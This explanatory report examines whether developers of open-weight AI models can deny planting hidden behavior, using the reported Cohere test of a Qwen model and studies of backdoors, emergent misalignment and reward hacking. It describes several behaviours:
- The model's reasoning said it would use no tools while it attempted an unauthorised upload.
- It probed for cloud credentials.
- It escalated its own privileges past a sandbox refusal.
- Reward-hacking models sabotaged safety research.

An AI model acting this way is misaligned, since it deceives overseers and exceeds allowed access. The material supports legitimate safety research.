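# Can a developer deny having planted hidden behavior in an open-weight AI model?

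## What is hidden behavior in an open-weight model, and why does it matter who gets the blame?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on Chinese models, defines weights as the part of the model that determines its output in response to an input. A large model has billions or trillions of them. Users can run an open-weight model on their own computers, adapt it to new work and build products on it without asking the developer.

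Hidden behavior is behavior that a model shows under some conditions, that its users weren't told about, and that ordinary testing doesn't reveal. It is planted if the developer put it there on purpose, but training can also produce odd behavior that nobody wanted, and people outside the company can sometimes influence what a model learns. Who gets the blame matters because fear of blame is one of the few things that might stop a developer from planting hidden behavior.

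### What open weights show

An outsider who has the weights can run the model ten thousand times, change one word of the prompt and count how often the output changes. She can also alter the weights and see what breaks. But she can't tell just by reading the weights why they have the values they do. A programmer writes ordinary software line by line, whereas a language model learns its behavior from enormous quantities of text. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, warns that corrupted training examples can bias a model while leaving "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system.

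Anyone tracing a behavior to its origin would want the training data, which most developers keep private. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called this the root problem with Alibaba's Qwen models. He argued that even with open weights, nobody can prove that a model couldn't add backdoors to the code it writes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise states that open weights permit more independent analysis but "do not certify benign training."

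A few developers do publish everything. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two Swiss models released with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. An investigator who found something strange in the final version could test the earlier copies to see when it appeared. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that searches a model's training data, 3.2 billion documents in one case, for text matching a passage the model wrote. Access to the data gives an investigator evidence to examine, but a match may not explain the model's behavior. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which a model acquired a backdoor although neither the condition that set it off nor the resulting behavior appeared in the training data.

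For the most popular models, she does not have it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found them most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and to what effect. IBM scored 95 out of 100. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30. Meta is American, though people often discuss secrecy about training data as if it were peculiar to China.

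### Where a behavior can enter

A model passes through many hands and several kinds of training before it reaches a customer, and control over it shifts along the way.

A developer starts training a model by collecting text, much of it from the public web. The developer decides which sites to copy and what to filter out, but strangers write the pages. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the easiest point of entry for an outsider, who needs no access to the company. But the outsider cannot be sure that a corrupted page will survive the filters or affect the model as intended.

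In pretraining, the model learns to predict this text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The first Apertus models trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developer runs this stage and chooses the mixture of data, though no one at the company could read more than a tiny fraction of it.

Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples that show how it should respond to requests. Companies draw most of these examples from private sources, so corrupting them generally takes an insider, who can also study the filters and design examples to pass them. However, some fine-tuning sets are public, and users can slightly influence a model that is trained on their ratings.

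Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs in a simulated computer, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The developer builds or buys the tasks and sets the scoring but doesn't choose the methods the model discovers, so a behavior can emerge at this stage that appears in no document. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on their models after fine-tuning, then trained them further on which of two answers is preferable.

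Some developers also use distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. If the other model belongs to a different company, that company shaped the answers, while the developer of the new model picked the questions and decided which answers to keep. Outsiders may not know that a model was distilled. In July 2026 US officials accused the Chinese startup Moonshot AI of distilling its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) judged the accusation technically weak because the release dates left little time for distillation.

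After a model is released, anyone with a copy can change it. People fine-tune it for special purposes, compress it to fit on smaller machines and upload the result under new names. Hugging Face (2026), the company that runs the main platform for sharing models, reports that independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and that many of them adapt and redistribute other people's models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such long supply chains give a single actor more chances to introduce harmful behavior and make it harder to determine who is accountable for the harm.

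### Trigger and payload

Suppose a coding model writes sound software for nearly everyone, but leaves out a security check somewhat more often when the prompt mentions that the customer is a US defense contractor. The mention of the contractor is the trigger, the condition that sets off the behavior. The weaker code is the payload, what the model does once triggered. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, defines a backdoor as a mapping from trigger to payload, so that the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger and does what an attacker chose when the trigger appears. A tester who never mentions a defense contractor will see only the normal behavior.

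The example has a real counterpart. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, reports an experiment by the security company Hirundo on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Hirundo had the model repeatedly build the same web service, where users log in and store a secret, and changed only the phrase identifying the customer. Hirundo then attacked each finished app with ready-made exploits. Across 190 apps for each customer, those for a US defense contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets.

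These differences are relative, and the Chinese contractor received hackable apps too. An American customer who found a hole in one app could not tell it from an ordinary mistake, because the pattern appears only in a comparison across hundreds of attempts. Hirundo also sells the remedy, a procedure for removing a model's political alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. It reports that all three gaps it had measured disappeared afterward, including one that had persisted when the prompt asked for secure code.

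It's hard to say what explains that last result. Someone may have trained the model to sabotage Beijing's opponents. Political training that Alibaba carried out for other reasons may just as easily have affected the model's programming. Chinese law gives developers an obvious reason for such training because, as Just Security notes, they must satisfy the government's content controls before offering a model to the public. A trade press report on the experiment was headlined *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US Contractor* (Arghire, 2026). The headline puts the model's nationality first, and a reader could easily take the experiment for proof of a plot.

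### Did it happen, who caused it, and was it meant?

People arguing about hidden behavior tend to conflate whether it occurred, who caused it, and whether they meant it. The first can be tested, and open weights make testing easier because a skeptic can download the same file and repeat the test. The second depends on the model's history. The third depends on what a person knew and wanted, which testing alone can't settle.

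Hirundo's experiment mainly provides evidence about whether the behavior occurs. It also provides a little evidence about the cause, because the company tested the model as Alibaba ships it, which makes later tampering unlikely. Corrupted web data and answers inherited from another model both remain possible explanations. The experiment provides no evidence about intent, and Luria's own description of the danger to customers begins "Whatever the cause". Much the same is true of the report in Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that a Qwen model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing.

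"The developer" is also a simplification. Banerjee and Aarne list recruits of foreign intelligence services and employees with grievances among the people who might corrupt a model from inside. If an engineer did this without management's knowledge, the engineer would have intended the behavior but the company would not have. That difference would probably matter to a court, though a customer may reasonably not care about it.

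### The deterrence argument

The case for trusting developers to police themselves is that an AI company depends on its reputation and would lose its customers if they found out it had sold sabotaged models. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge such reputational incentives but doubt that market incentives alone will fund the necessary defenses. They also say that a state that attacks American AI companies risks diplomatic consequences and retaliation if investigators identify it. The same reasoning could apply to a government that pressures a developer in its own country.

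The argument depends on four steps: someone finds the behavior, investigators trace it to the developer, customers or officials come to believe that the developer intended it, and they then punish the developer, for example by buying elsewhere or banning the model. The threat of punishment is much less likely to deter a developer that expects any one of these steps to fail.

Most technical work on backdoors is about discovering them, and the means to punish developers already exist. During the Kimi K3 dispute, US officials floated banning Chinese models from government systems and declaring an emergency to restrict commercial transactions involving them. The weaker steps are tracing a backdoor to whoever planted it and showing intent, and an accused developer has three excuses that target those steps.

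The developer can say that the behavior was an accident of training. It then admits that the model misbehaves and that its own work caused this, and denies only the intent. Or it can say that an outsider poisoned the data by putting text where the developer would collect it. In that case the published weights still contain the behavior, but the outsider is the one who intended it. The remaining excuse is that someone altered the model after release, so the developer's own files are clean and the fault lies in a copy. The developer admits the least with this excuse, but it is also the easiest to check, since anyone can download and test the official weights.

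A developer does not have to prove an innocent explanation for hidden behavior, or even settle on one. It has deniability as long as the evidence leaves at least one innocent explanation possible, and secrecy about training data makes such explanations hard to rule out. The same secrecy hurts an honest developer, who may be unable to show that the behavior was an accident.

### Why the question is live

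Chinese open-weight models have spread widely, and their developers withhold the training data. Hugging Face reported that these models made up 41% of its downloads in the year to March 2026, the largest share of any country. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and counted 1.15 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million. By February 2026, 70% of new adaptations started from a Chinese model, so a hidden behavior that survived adaptation could spread to many models made by other developers.

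More recent figures are larger and harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. But a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA gives the same 3 billion as a running total. Download counts are also a rough measure. Lambert and Brand explain that automated systems download the same files repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people adds only one download. Alibaba's lead is large enough that it would remain even if such errors were considerable.

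Researchers consulted by Nikkei Asia doubted that any of these models contains a planted backdoor, but they did not rule it out. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University pointed out that a model running on a customer's own infrastructure cannot send that customer's data to Beijing. This eases some of the concern about spying, at least where the customer controls what the model can connect to. It is less reassuring in the coding example, where the finished software carries the weakness outside the customer's infrastructure.

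Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, called deliberate backdoors "theoretically possible" but said that current models struggle to retain conditional triggers reliably, and that he knew of no documented case. However, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites backdoors introduced during fine-tuning that worked more than 90% of the time. Corso's point about documented cases is stronger, but it is difficult to know how much it shows, because documenting a case would require establishing who caused the behavior and that they meant to. An investigator with only the weights may never be able to do that.

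## What happened when a Qwen model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing?

On October 26, 2026, the Canadian company Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses and governments, announced that one of Alibaba's newest models had tried to send a file to Beijing during a security test. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, is an open-weight preview of the architecture of Alibaba's upcoming Qwen4 family. Alibaba had scheduled its release for late August, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026). By October 27, it had more than three million downloads on Hugging Face, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a German account of the case.

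Cohere presented the incident as evidence against the belief that a model running on the customer's own servers can't leak data. That belief is less sound when the model is an agent, meaning it can issue commands on a computer as well as write text, and that computer is connected to the internet.

### The upload attempt

Cohere was testing the model as an agent inside a sandbox, an environment with no connection to the outside. The task was purely defensive and came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents the work of a security analyst. Attackers often get into a machine by making it download and run a script. The model had to write a rule to detect this when the download used curl, a common command-line tool for transferring files.

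The attempt happened on Friday, October 23, according to the Ukrainian report *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026). The model wrote in its reasoning that it would call no tools. It then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, and tried to upload a short test string to a storage bucket on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing. The sandbox blocked the request. Cohere said that on a developer's laptop with normal network access, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone ..."

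Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, points out that the model tried to upload only the fixed test string, and none of the folder contents or network settings it had just looked up. If the request had gone through, the bucket's owner would have learned little more than that some machine could reach it.

The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, then tried to upload the file. *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮* (林, 2026) reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called this mismatch the most disturbing part, because a customer who monitored the model's reasoning would have had no warning. The mismatch may be a sign of confusion rather than concealment. KIberblick, citing The Register, reports that the model also referred in the same reasoning to an earlier conversation that had never taken place.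 If the model was confused, its statement that it would use no tools is poor evidence of a plan to hide anything.

### How rare it was

When Cohere reran the same prompt from the start, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere put the rate of such upload attempts at fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its evaluation runs. By its calculation, a service that handles 10 million agent actions a week could still see up to 100 attempts.

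The rate covers all of Cohere's evaluation calls, so it doesn't show how often this task leads to an upload. But a rate that low would make the behavior hard to reproduce. If the chance of an upload on a fresh run were exactly one in 100,000, an investigator who ran the task 10,000 times would have about a 10% chance of seeing one. She would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance, and few skeptics will pay for that many.

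The normal result on re-running also counts a little against a backdoor, because the prompt as a whole evidently isn't a reliable trigger. Something the model wrote along the way might have triggered the upload, but then the developer would have built a backdoor for spying that almost never activates. Such a backdoor would be harder to notice, but nearly useless against any particular target.

### What prefilling measured

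Cohere could hardly ever observe this event, so it used prefilling to study it. In prefilling, a tester writes the opening of the model's answer and lets the model continue. This works because a language model continues from inserted text much as it would from its own. Cohere gave Qwen the beginning of the original trace, the log of what the model had written and done, and an unfinished command. It then collected hundreds of completions at each step.

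Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that in 23% to 36% of completions, the model tried to reach the address from which servers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft fetch their temporary access keys. Nothing about that address points to China. Cohere interpreted the attempts as efforts to obtain credentials, but acknowledged that the sandbox had no live credentials and that the behavior didn't prove intent.

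Cohere then extended the unfinished command with an option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. An option that saves a download needs something to download, so a web address is almost the only sensible continuation. The jump to 92% mainly shows that the model can use curl correctly. If both pairs of figures are shares of all completions, about one address in eight was on the watchlist before the change and one in four after it, so most of the increase in watchlisted hosts came from the model producing far more addresses of every kind. The starting figure is also unreliable, since 0.5% of a few hundred completions is only one or two. Finally, the option saves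 incoming data, whereas the original incident was an attempt to send data out.

Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports a broader objection from critics that by supplying the start of a network command, Cohere had steered the model toward the behavior it claimed to be investigating. The critics are right about what the percentages mean. The chance that the model uploads something to a given server is the chance that it starts a network command multiplied by the chance that it then picks that server. Prefilling the command sets the first chance to one, so the test measures only the second. Quoting 92% as the rate at which Qwen contacts strange servers is therefore a serious mistake.

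Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without any such help. That is also right, and the steering objection doesn't apply to that attempt. But it is a single event, and there is little public evidence for it. Cohere released its trace on Hugging Face on the Monday evening, along with a script for reproducing the completions. KIberblick reports that the release contained one trace, which stops before the result of the upload command, and that the script only has the model continue text from a point just before the web address.

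### The Check Point replays

Three days after the announcement, the security company Check Point published its own tests in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It had the model complete the recorded command 64 times, starting from a point after the test string and before the destination. In *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, an analysis for the threat-intelligence publisher AlphaHunt, Wes (2026) reports that the model produced 52 distinct destinations, some of which looked like local machines and some of which were not valid addresses.

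The model produced 52 different destinations in 64 tries, so no single one can have come up more than 13 times, about a fifth of the total. Someone who wanted to collect stolen data would need it to arrive at a server they controlled. If the developer had trained the model to use one particular server, that server's name should have appeared repeatedly in this test. KIberblick also mentions hosts belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, as well as placeholders, among 64 generated addresses. In Cohere's own completions, a host on Alibaba Cloud was the most common. These results are consistent with the model guessing, with some bias toward its maker's infrastructure.

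In another experiment, Check Point started from an earlier point in the trace and swapped the order in which a command checked for two download tools, curl and wget. This changed how often the model went on to contact the network with curl. Language models are often sensitive to such trivial changes, so the model's behavior looks more like autocompletion than carrying out a plan, although a badly made backdoor could be sensitive to them too.

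The replays can't show why the model began an upload, because both experiments start after it has entered a tool call. Check Point acknowledges this limit, and Wes considers it decisive. The experiments are evidence about where an upload would go once the model had started to make one. An investigator would most like to know how often a fresh run of the task reaches that point, which is still unknown.

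Franzen notes that Cohere also published no equivalent results for Meta's or OpenAI's open models, for DeepSeek or Kimi, or for its own models. If an American model, given the same opening, wrote Amazon addresses as often as Qwen wrote Alibaba ones, Qwen's choice of the Beijing bucket would look like an ordinary preference for familiar infrastructure. Running this control experiment would be far easier than waiting for a spontaneous upload, and the public would probably have learned more from it than from any of the percentages.

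### Four explanations

Most outside researchers favored the explanation that the model had picked up the upload as a habit in training. Сизов explains that if the practice environments in which Alibaba trained the model regularly stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to put files there by default. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, wrote that the affair was overblown and that he was "guessing it's a training artifact." The AI developer Eugene Cheah asked whether a future Cohere model would deserve the same suspicion if it wrote code pointing back to Cohere's training environment. Сизов's report links the researchers' quick dismissal of espionage to a post by Nathan Lambert, coauthor of *The ATOM Report*.

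This explanation accounts for the Alibaba address, the harmless test string, and why the model checked the machine's tools first, as an agent in a practice environment might. But nobody outside Alibaba has seen the environments, so nobody outside can confirm that they stored files this way, and Karvonen was right to say he was guessing.

A second group thought that the model was trying to do its job. Someone who writes detection rules may first run a harmless version of the attack to see what it leaves in the logs. One such person, posting as "developing valhalla," called the incident "a nothingburger." Another, Kostas, separated the security lapse from the motive: "Unnecessary and potentially unsafe? Absolutely. Malicious? Not necessarily." But the rule concerned downloading and running a script, and the model tried to upload a string. As Franzen observes, that would not have tested the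 rule. It might have tested whether the network worked.

The model may also have made up the address. A user on X posted a screenshot of an Alibaba Cloud error for the bucket, and VentureBeat then queried the address and got a message that the bucket did not exist. It could still have existed on October 23, because an owner could have deleted it after the announcement. But together with the scattered destinations in the replays, the missing bucket makes an invented address the most likely explanation. An invented address is compatible with a training habit, since a model trained on many Alibaba bucket names would invent similar ones.

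The remaining explanation is that Alibaba, or someone inside it, planted the channel deliberately. None of the people named in the coverage claimed to have evidence for this. Cohere kept the possibility open but declined to go further, and its three founders emphasized different points. Gomez stressed the silent reasoning. Nick Frosst warned that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting," according to Constantin, but said it was unclear whether this was an accident of training. Ivan Zhang sounded the most doubtful. "It's really hard to assign intention or motivation," he told TechCrunch, adding that Cohere had seen its own models pick up odd habits and try to break out of their sandboxes.

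Qwen behaved similarly in another of Cohere's tests, which involved no Chinese server. The model tried to create a disk in the computer's memory without administrator rights, was refused, and then used a Linux feature to give itself those rights within an isolated part of the system. This is some evidence that the model tends to push past restrictions in general, and that the Beijing address was incidental.

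On the evidence, a deliberate channel is the least likely of the four explanations, because it would have to open almost never, carry no data, and lead to a bucket that nobody can find. But the evidence bears only on this one event. Replaying a single trace, however many times, can't rule out a different planted behavior elsewhere in the same weights.

### What reviewers concluded, and what Cohere had to gain

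According to Bot Mutiny, a reader who was skeptical at first reviewed the released traces and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that Qwen was deliberately hiding its intent. Wes similarly wrote on November 12 that the evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor."

These verdicts are fair, but they could hardly have been different, because the trace would look the same if an engineer at Alibaba had deliberately trained the model to behave this way. Cohere made a similar point, writing that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can say whether the behavior was an artifact or intended.

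People immediately questioned Cohere's motives. The company competes with Alibaba for business customers and markets its own models to governments as "sovereign" AI. Those models, which its post advertised, become more appealing if officials distrust free Chinese alternatives. The test came from Cohere Cyber, a new business connected with Cohere's planned purchase of the security company AISLE. Cohere also asked governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers, though Zhang said he wasn't asking for full regulation of open-weight models.

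The conflict of interest does not make the trace false. A company trying to smear a rival would probably not have published the innocent explanation alongside its accusation, or released a script that others could use to challenge its claims. But the conflict lets an accused developer question the accuser's motives as well as point to the possibility of an accident. Hirundo, which measured the differences in Qwen's code, sells a remedy for them, and Cohere sells a substitute for the model. Searching for rare behavior is expensive, and the companies willing to pay for it will often have something to sell.

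### Alibaba's silence and the aftermath

Alibaba does not appear to have replied. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that the company was not immediately available outside business hours. VentureBeat asked Alibaba and the Qwen team for comment, but neither VentureBeat nor The Register had received an answer by October 27, and no later statement is known.

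It is hard to find any harm that this silence caused. There is no public sign that a customer dropped the model or that a regulator opened an inquiry into it. The US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, but that was the week before Cohere's announcement and concerned a different company. The count of three million downloads dates from the day after the announcement, too early to show any reaction, and there is no comparable later figure. Customers could therefore have left unnoticed, particularly companies that run the model privately and have no reason to announce that they have stopped.

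On November 16, three weeks after the accusation, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which scored higher on coding than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

The case mostly created work for the people who run the model, not for Alibaba, and most of the advice to customers was about their own systems. KIberblick told them to block outgoing connections by default, to log every command an agent attempts, and to do the same for any other model, because the developer's intent hardly matters to someone running an agent. Zhang said that companies should treat an open model like any program downloaded from the internet. Wes went further and recommended not giving this model broad autonomy until someone had investigated it. That would penalize Alibaba only lightly, because customers could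 follow the advice and keep using Qwen.

### Who supplied the excuse

Outside researchers made the accident the leading explanation within hours. Franzen's article, first published on the day of the announcement, quotes Karvonen, Cheah and several others, and reports that the criticism began before Cohere released its trace. Many people had therefore made up their minds before there was much to examine. None of the critics Franzen quotes suggested that an outsider had poisoned the training data or that someone had altered the model after release, and they had no need to, because an accident was so easy to imagine.

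Cohere, which made the accusation, was also the first to offer an innocent explanation. It said in its announcement that the behavior might be left over from training, and Reuters, reporting the same day, gave Cohere's example of data that nobody had removed from the training environments. Outside researchers then argued that this explanation was probably correct, before the developer had commented.

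They may well have been correct. Alibaba could have strengthened their case by describing where its training environments stored files, or by releasing a few of them. It had little reason to, because a developer that commits to one account of an incident risks being contradicted by later evidence.

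## Can training produce suspicious behavior that nobody intended?

Outside researchers blamed the Qwen upload on training, although they had no access to the model's training data. Their guess is reasonable only if ordinary training sometimes produces behavior that looks planted. Experiments published since 2025 show that it does, and that such accidental behavior can have a trigger.

### Emergent misalignment

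In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests whose answers contained security holes and gave no warning of them. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected. But it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The original team called this effect emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts behaving badly in general.

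The insecure code alone didn't explain the result. The team trained another model on the same code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure examples for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. That model behaved normally on the standard test questions, as did one trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues suggested that training examples in which the user requests insecure code are consistent with a well-meaning assistant, while examples in which the assistant secretly supplies it are easier to explain as the work of a malicious one.

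How often the effect appears depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known rate of 20% bad answers came from eight questions that the original team picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer figure. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open-weight models they found it consistently in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters. Model size alone can't explain this, because the original team also saw the effect in Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, according to Nature Asia.

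Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread so widely, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports. The spread is also hard to measure, because scores can change substantially when different judges rate the same answers. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity while processing a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterward. A developer might therefore be able to anticipate some of the misalignment.

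These experiments help an accused developer because they show that a small cause in training can have large effects on a model's other behavior. The help is limited, though, because the experimenters deliberately put the insecure code into the training data and were surprised only that the bad behavior spread beyond code. A developer that blames emergent misalignment implies that its own training contained bad examples of some kind, and an investigator can ask where they came from. The answer can be innocent. Dubiński and colleagues note that companies assemble training data from several internal teams and outside suppliers, and that some practice tasks accidentally reward cheating.

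### Triggers that nobody designed

In a real company, bad examples would make up a small part of mostly good data. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them ordinary and 20% poisonous, with every poisonous recipe being for fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It also gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. The researchers chose to poison only the fish recipes, but they hadn't taught the model to give harmful advice about boredom or making money.

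The effect was stronger with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when far more of the training data was insecure code.

Trying to repair a model can produce the same pattern. The researchers further trained a GPT-4o model, previously trained only on insecure code, on 10,000 examples of good conversation. It then passed the standard tests almost perfectly, but still gave bad answers 0.41% of the time when given the Python instruction, about ten times as often as with ordinary prompts. So a developer who honestly tries to fix a misbehaving model could release one with hidden behavior as a result.

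One safeguard even became a trigger. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples plus 90, all in a distinctive format, in which the assistant's answers matched Hitler's biography. During training they added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, hoping the model would associate the odd answers with the instruction and behave normally without it. This mostly worked. But when they supplied the instruction again, along with the distinctive format, the model gave its name as Hitler nearly every time. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behavior at substantial rates, as did requests that shared only a few words with the original instruction.

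Dubiński and colleagues liken this kind of behavior to a backdoor that a model learns incidentally. They also warn that someone who doesn't know what the bad training data looked like is unlikely to guess the trigger. This is a serious problem for an outside investigator, but less of an excuse for the developer, which has the data.

### Habits learned from rewards and formatting

Accidental habits also turn up in commercial products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models began mentioning goblins so often. While training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 80 times as often as other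 responses. The habit still spread to the other personalities through a feedback loop in training.

An outsider would have seen a setting that reliably triggered a strange behavior and might have wondered who arranged it. OpenAI could answer that question because it had records of what it had rewarded during training.

More worrying habits come from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, for example by fooling the program that checks its work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) notes that researchers have documented this across many reinforcement learning systems and increasingly in models that use tools. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2025 that learning to reward hack can lead to broader misbehavior, as training on insecure code can. Models that learned to cheat on realistic programming tasks later sabotaged safety research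 in some tests. Ordinary safety training then eliminated the misbehavior in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread from cheating to broader misalignment in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and hints about how to cheat. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. One of their misalignment tests gave the model a chance to frame a colleague for a compliance violation to expand its own role.

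Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem, and their failed attempt is better evidence about accidents than the reproduction is. They first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described this sort of cheating as acceptable and useful to developers. The model seemed to accept the idea and defended it when questioned. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. The researchers had chosen the documents carefully, yet got the opposite of what they wanted. Someone who knew only about the documents and the outcome could easily have inferred the wrong motive.

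Less dramatic accidents are very common. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for behavior that appears in the wrong context and found it in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. When the researchers reworded the prompts they had found and ran them repeatedly, the models' failure rates were generally in the tens of percent.

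Murray and colleagues traced several such failures in Tülu 3 to its training data, which its developers have released. The model sometimes wrote computer code when a user merely used formal language. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single set of programming exercises. The model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because about 250 examples had taught it to reject similarly worded false claims about inventors. When the researchers trained new models without those examples, or with true claims added for balance, the mistake became less common. This is good evidence that the mistake was accidental, but nobody outside Alibaba or DeepSeek can run the same experiment on those companies' models.

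### Natural backdoors in code models

An investigator who suspects a backdoor can search for its trigger using a method called trigger inversion. A program picks an output and looks for a string of text that pushes the model toward that output on many different inputs. Defenders developed the method to recover triggers that attackers had inserted. But when Chen, Sun and colleagues applied it to models that nobody had attacked, they also found working triggers (*Securing Code Understanding*, 2026).

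The researchers tested six models that analyze computer code in 44 scenarios. In one task, the model had to decide whether a piece of code was defective, and the researchers searched for a variable name that would reverse its verdict. The names they found reversed an average of 68% of verdicts for UniXcoder, 38% for CodeBERT and about 6% for CodeT5. Triggers were weaker when the model had to write something. Triggers meant to make a model summarize code with the opposite of the right word, such as "open" for "close", worked an average of 5.4% of the time for StarCoder and 7.1% for a small DeepSeek model. For comparison, backdoors that the researchers inserted deliberately worked nearly 100% of the time on the defect task.

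Chen and colleagues tested two possible causes of these triggers, skewed words in the training data and the learning process, and their evidence supports only the first. They counted a word as skewed if its association with a particular output was more than three standard deviations above average. In the search and summary tasks they examined, every trigger contained at least one skewed word, and removing it usually weakened the trigger much more than removing another word did. But the most skewed words worked little better than random ones when used alone, so a trigger seems to need a combination of words. The researchers also varied seven aspects of the learning process, such as its speed and duration, for CodeBERT on the defect task. The triggers' success rate stayed near 40% throughout, which suggests that the learning process contributes little.

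It is debatable whether these count as backdoors. A search program assembled the triggers, and some are strings that no programmer would write. One combines five words, including one that never appears in the relevant dataset. Machine-learning models have long been vulnerable to artificial inputs designed to confuse them, and a skeptic could say that Chen and colleagues found more such inputs. They reply that their triggers exploit associations the model learned from its data. The experiment with removed words supports this claim, at least for the tasks where they ran it.

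An investigator who searches a suspicious model for triggers and finds one that works has not shown that anyone inserted it, because the same search also finds triggers in models that nobody has attacked. She needs to know how strong a trigger the search finds in comparable unattacked models. Finding the same trigger in two companies' models also doesn't show that the companies conspired, because Chen and colleagues found that natural triggers often carry over between models that share training data. One trigger found in a small model distilled from GPT-3.5 also worked on GPT-3.5, but only 12% of the time, and two others failed.

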